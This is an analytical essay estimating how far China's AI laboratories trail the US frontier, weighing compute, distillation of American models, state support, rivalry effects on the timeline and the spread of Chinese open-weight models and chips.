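Chinese researchers can read about newer methods and invent their own, but the simple formula assumes that a follower uses the methods the leader had when the leader trained with the same amount of compute. DeepSeek trained R1 with about a fifth of the compute that OpenAI had used for GPT-4 almost two years earlier, and R1 scored 13.6 points higher than GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index.

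Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of m each year, and that followers learn them immediately. The gap is then

years = ln k / ln(g × m)

With g = 5 and m = 3, an eightfold deficit puts China about 9 months behind instead of 15. If new methods take six months to reach Chinese laboratories, the lag is about 12 months. Published research can therefore explain much of the difference between the predicted and observed gaps, but probably not all.

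Another explanation is distillation, in which a developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to imitate the answers. Companies routinely use this method to make small models from their own large ones, but US developers forbid rivals to use it on their models. Copying answers costs much less than discovering how to produce them, because the stronger model's developer has already paid for the failed experiments.

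US officials think Chinese developers have distilled American models on a large scale. The Korea Times reports that in September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency accused them of aggressive and targeted distillation. House Homeland Security Committee (2026) attributes much of China's apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how many months distillation saved.

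Claims about particular models are harder to confirm. In Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), researchers at the security company Graphistry suggest that Z.ai may have distilled GLM-5.2 from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai didn't respond to Axios. GPT-5.5 came out less than eight weeks before GLM-5.2, so Z.ai could have used GPT-5.5's answers only in the last stages of training.

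Distilled models may also do worse on tasks that differ from the ones their developers copied. This would fit DeepSeek V4's weak results on private tests, and The Decoder suggests distillation may explain Kimi K3's weakness on cybersecurity tasks. But a model trained with too little compute, or on too few hacking tasks, could have the same weaknesses.

US developers can make distillation harder by blocking suspicious accounts or releasing their best models to fewer customers. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, provides a way to think about the effect. If a developer has several independent routes to a capability, and each has a constant chance of succeeding in any month, then

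average wait = 1 / (1/w₁ + 1/w₂ + …)

where each w is the average wait if that route were the only one. Suppose a Chinese laboratory would need 15 months with its own research alone, 20 with distillation alone and 30 with other developers' open releases alone. With all three it would wait less than 7 months, and without distillation it would wait 10. These waits are invented, and real laboratories combine the routes, but the example shows why stopping distillation could widen the gap by a few months without restoring the full 15.

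### Private laboratories and public help

Private companies made nearly all of the Chinese models in these comparisons, and the state's part in their early history was mostly indirect.

| Developer | Origin | Early money | State's part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng, 2023 | Liang's hedge fund, High-Flyer | State shareholders from 2026 |
| Moonshot | Yang Zhilin, 2023 | Private investors, including Alibaba | Yang's earlier work at a state-backed laboratory |
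| Z.ai | Tsinghua University researchers, 2019 | Venture capital | A state university and investment from local state funds |
| Alibaba | An internet company, 1999 | Its own business | A place on the "national team" |

High-Flyer is the clearest case of a private company doing what a state program might have done. In 2021, before the export controls and ChatGPT, it used trading profits to build a cluster of about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips. The researchers who used it already had experience with large clusters when DeepSeek started.

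Z.ai is the hardest of the four to classify. It depends on private customers and shareholders, and its shares have traded in Hong Kong since January 2026. But its founders came from a state university, and local governments invested in it to attract it. According to CAISI, its revenue was only $105 million in 2025, so it relied heavily on outside capital.

Outside capital matters to all of China's leading AI companies. Epoch AI finds that the top six earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. State-linked investors put about 28 billion yuan into DeepSeek's second funding round. That would buy about 37,000 H200s at the unofficial price of October 2026, but a larger budget doesn't help much when chips are scarce.

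The House committee says that state policy and capital back China's strategy of distributing open-weight models around the world. That may be true, but it doesn't necessarily explain how private laboratories learned to make the models.

### How many months did the state add?

This section estimates how much later today's Chinese models would have arrived without the state's chip and AI drive, if export controls and ordinary public universities had stayed the same. Nobody can observe this delay, so the estimates rest on explicit assumptions.

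| | Low | Middle | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extra compute for the leading laboratories | 10% | 30% | 100% |
| Value of that compute, with g = 5 | 0.7 months | 2 months | 5 months |
| State-backed research and recruitment | 0 | 1 month | 2 months |
| Cost of limits on foreign chips | −1 month | −1 month | 0 |
| Net gain | about 0 | about 2 months | about 7 months |

The middle case starts from the national totals. In late 2026, Chinese companies had roughly 5 million H100-equivalents available, about 2 million of them from Chinese chips. If half of the Chinese chips would not exist without state support, that support raised the total from 4 to 5 million, or by 25 percent. Cheap power and data center sites might bring the increase to 30 percent for the laboratories.

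The low case assumes that little of this compute reached the laboratories. They still train mostly on Nvidia chips, and many domestic chips sit in provincial data centers. The high case would require the state to be responsible for every Chinese chip, which would raise the total from 3 to 5 million. The state would also have to be responsible for much of the laboratories' access to Nvidia chips and the money to pay for them.

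The allowance for research and recruitment is the least certain estimate in the table. It covers benefits such as the early experience some founders gained at state-backed laboratories. It excludes the universities that trained most of China's researchers because they existed long before the drive began, though including them would make the state's contribution much larger.

In the low and middle cases, China loses time mainly because of the 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong. They would add about 12 percent to China's compute, worth 0.8 months of progress. Official pressure to train on Huawei chips may also have delayed DeepSeek. The high case assumes that better Huawei chips and software have already made up for these losses.

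If Chinese laboratories learn new methods immediately, a given percentage increase in compute yields about 40% fewer months of progress. The high estimate then falls to about 5 months, while the middle estimate stays close to 2. It is therefore reasonable to credit state support with about two months of progress so far, but more than six months would be hard to justify.

The state's contribution could grow later in the decade. If US rules cut off rented compute and smuggled chips, the laboratories would have to get a larger share of their compute from Chinese factories. State support would then account for more months of progress, even if the total gap increased.

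### Does a follower move the world's timeline?

Suppose a US laboratory would build transformative AI in January 2032 and a Chinese one seven months later. If state support brings the Chinese date forward by two months, the technology still first appears in January 2032. This is the main argument that China's drive has little effect on the world's timeline.

The argument needs a small correction because nobody knows who will be first. If a Chinese laboratory has a 10 percent chance of being first, bringing all Chinese dates forward by two months brings the expected world date forward by about 10 percent of two months, or six days. With a 25 percent chance and a gain of seven months, the expected world date comes forward by a little under two months. These calculations leave out any effect of Chinese progress on developers elsewhere.

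### If China overtakes

To catch up within three years, a Chinese laboratory that is seven months behind the US frontier would have to make 43 months of progress in 36. That is only 19 percent faster than the US pace, but Huawei's output of compute will probably shrink relative to Nvidia's by 2028 unless Huawei gets foreign memory. Distillation also becomes less useful as a laboratory approaches the frontier, because it runs out of stronger models to copy. A Chinese breakthrough that makes compute less important could still change the outcome.

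Pooling China's AI chips under one developer would have a larger effect. If the leading laboratory had a fifth of all the laboratories' compute, giving it the rest would advance it by 12 months according to the simple formula, or 7 if methods spread immediately. In theory, this could roughly close the observed gap. The gain would come only once, and the US government could respond by pooling American chips.

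In *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, China's leader nationalizes AI research in mid-2026. The laboratories join a collective led by a fictional company, DeepCent, and most new chips go to a giant data center next to a nuclear power plant. China remains behind, but its spies narrow the gap in early 2027 by stealing the best US model. In one of the two endings, American decision-makers refuse to slow AI development because China is only months behind.

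China's AI laboratories were still separate companies in late 2026, so *AI 2027* was wrong about the date of their nationalization. Its account of how China could affect the timeline is more plausible. In the scenario, nationalization affects the timeline more through the American reaction to it than through what DeepCent builds.

### If rivalry speeds up American developers

Small changes in the United States can affect the world's AI timeline more than large ones in China. If fear of China led the top US developer to use 30 percent more compute, the frontier would move forward by about two months. If that fear prevented a three-month pause by all the leading US developers, the frontier would be up to three months further ahead.

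Officials already use Chinese progress as an argument against slowing AI development. After Moonshot released Kimi K3, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, argued that the United States couldn't afford to slow it with excessive regulation, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. The argument is politically effective whether the gap is four months or nine. But a seven-month gap means US developers could pause for three months and still be ahead, as long as they protected their models from theft and distillation.

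China's drive probably affects US spending less than the political rhetoric suggests, because American developers compete mainly with each other. Still, if Chinese competition caused even 10 percent of the $764 billion that five American technology companies planned to spend in 2026, that share would equal about three quarters of what their four Chinese counterparts planned to spend. But chip factories were already close to full capacity, so some of the extra money would have raised prices instead of adding compute.

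Competition can also slow American developers. Kimi K3 is cheap and anyone can download it. NDTV reports that Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the Arena benchmark, said investors may have to rethink their assumptions if businesses choose such models over expensive American ones. Lower revenue would leave US laboratories with less to spend on training.

Better Chinese models might increase support for limits on AI. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* predicts that China will have models as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos within months. It argues that shared fear of cyberattacks is pushing Washington and Beijing toward similar rules on who can use such models. If they did adopt similar rules, Chinese progress would make a joint slowdown easier to negotiate. However, the report also predicts that Chinese progress will increase calls for tighter controls on China.

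Rivalry is still the most likely way for China to change the world's AI timeline, and on net it probably brings AI sooner. If there is a one in three chance that fear of China prevents a three-month pause, the expected speedup is one month. The Chinese state would be only partly responsible for this, because private laboratories made the models that alarmed Washington and American politicians had their own reasons for opposing regulation.

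### If Chinese models and chips spread

Chinese open-weight models help researchers who can't afford the best American ones. In AISI's tests, one long simulated cyberattack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, though the Claude model got further. At those prices, a university group could run about 70 experiments with DeepSeek for the price of one with Claude. Jin and colleagues find that US and Chinese researchers use Chinese open-weight models at similar rates, and that other developers' modified versions often match or surpass the originals.

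Most of this help goes to people who aren't at the frontier. Commey's analysis implies that releasing a model adds most to the capabilities of those who would otherwise wait longest for an equivalent. OpenAI and Anthropic already have better models, so they gain little from downloading Kimi K3. Open-weight releases are therefore more likely to affect how many people can build advanced AI than to change when someone first builds transformative AI.

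Published methods are an exception, because the leaders can use them too. If a Chinese paper showed US developers how to train with 10 percent less compute, it would bring the frontier forward by up to 0.8 months. US developers might have found the same improvement themselves a few months later, in which case the gain would be temporary.

Chinese chips are too scarce to have much effect outside China, and Huawei has paused its global rollout to serve domestic customers. Even if Huawei gave its entire 2026 production to the leading US developers and this increased their compute by 4 percent, the frontier would advance by about nine days.
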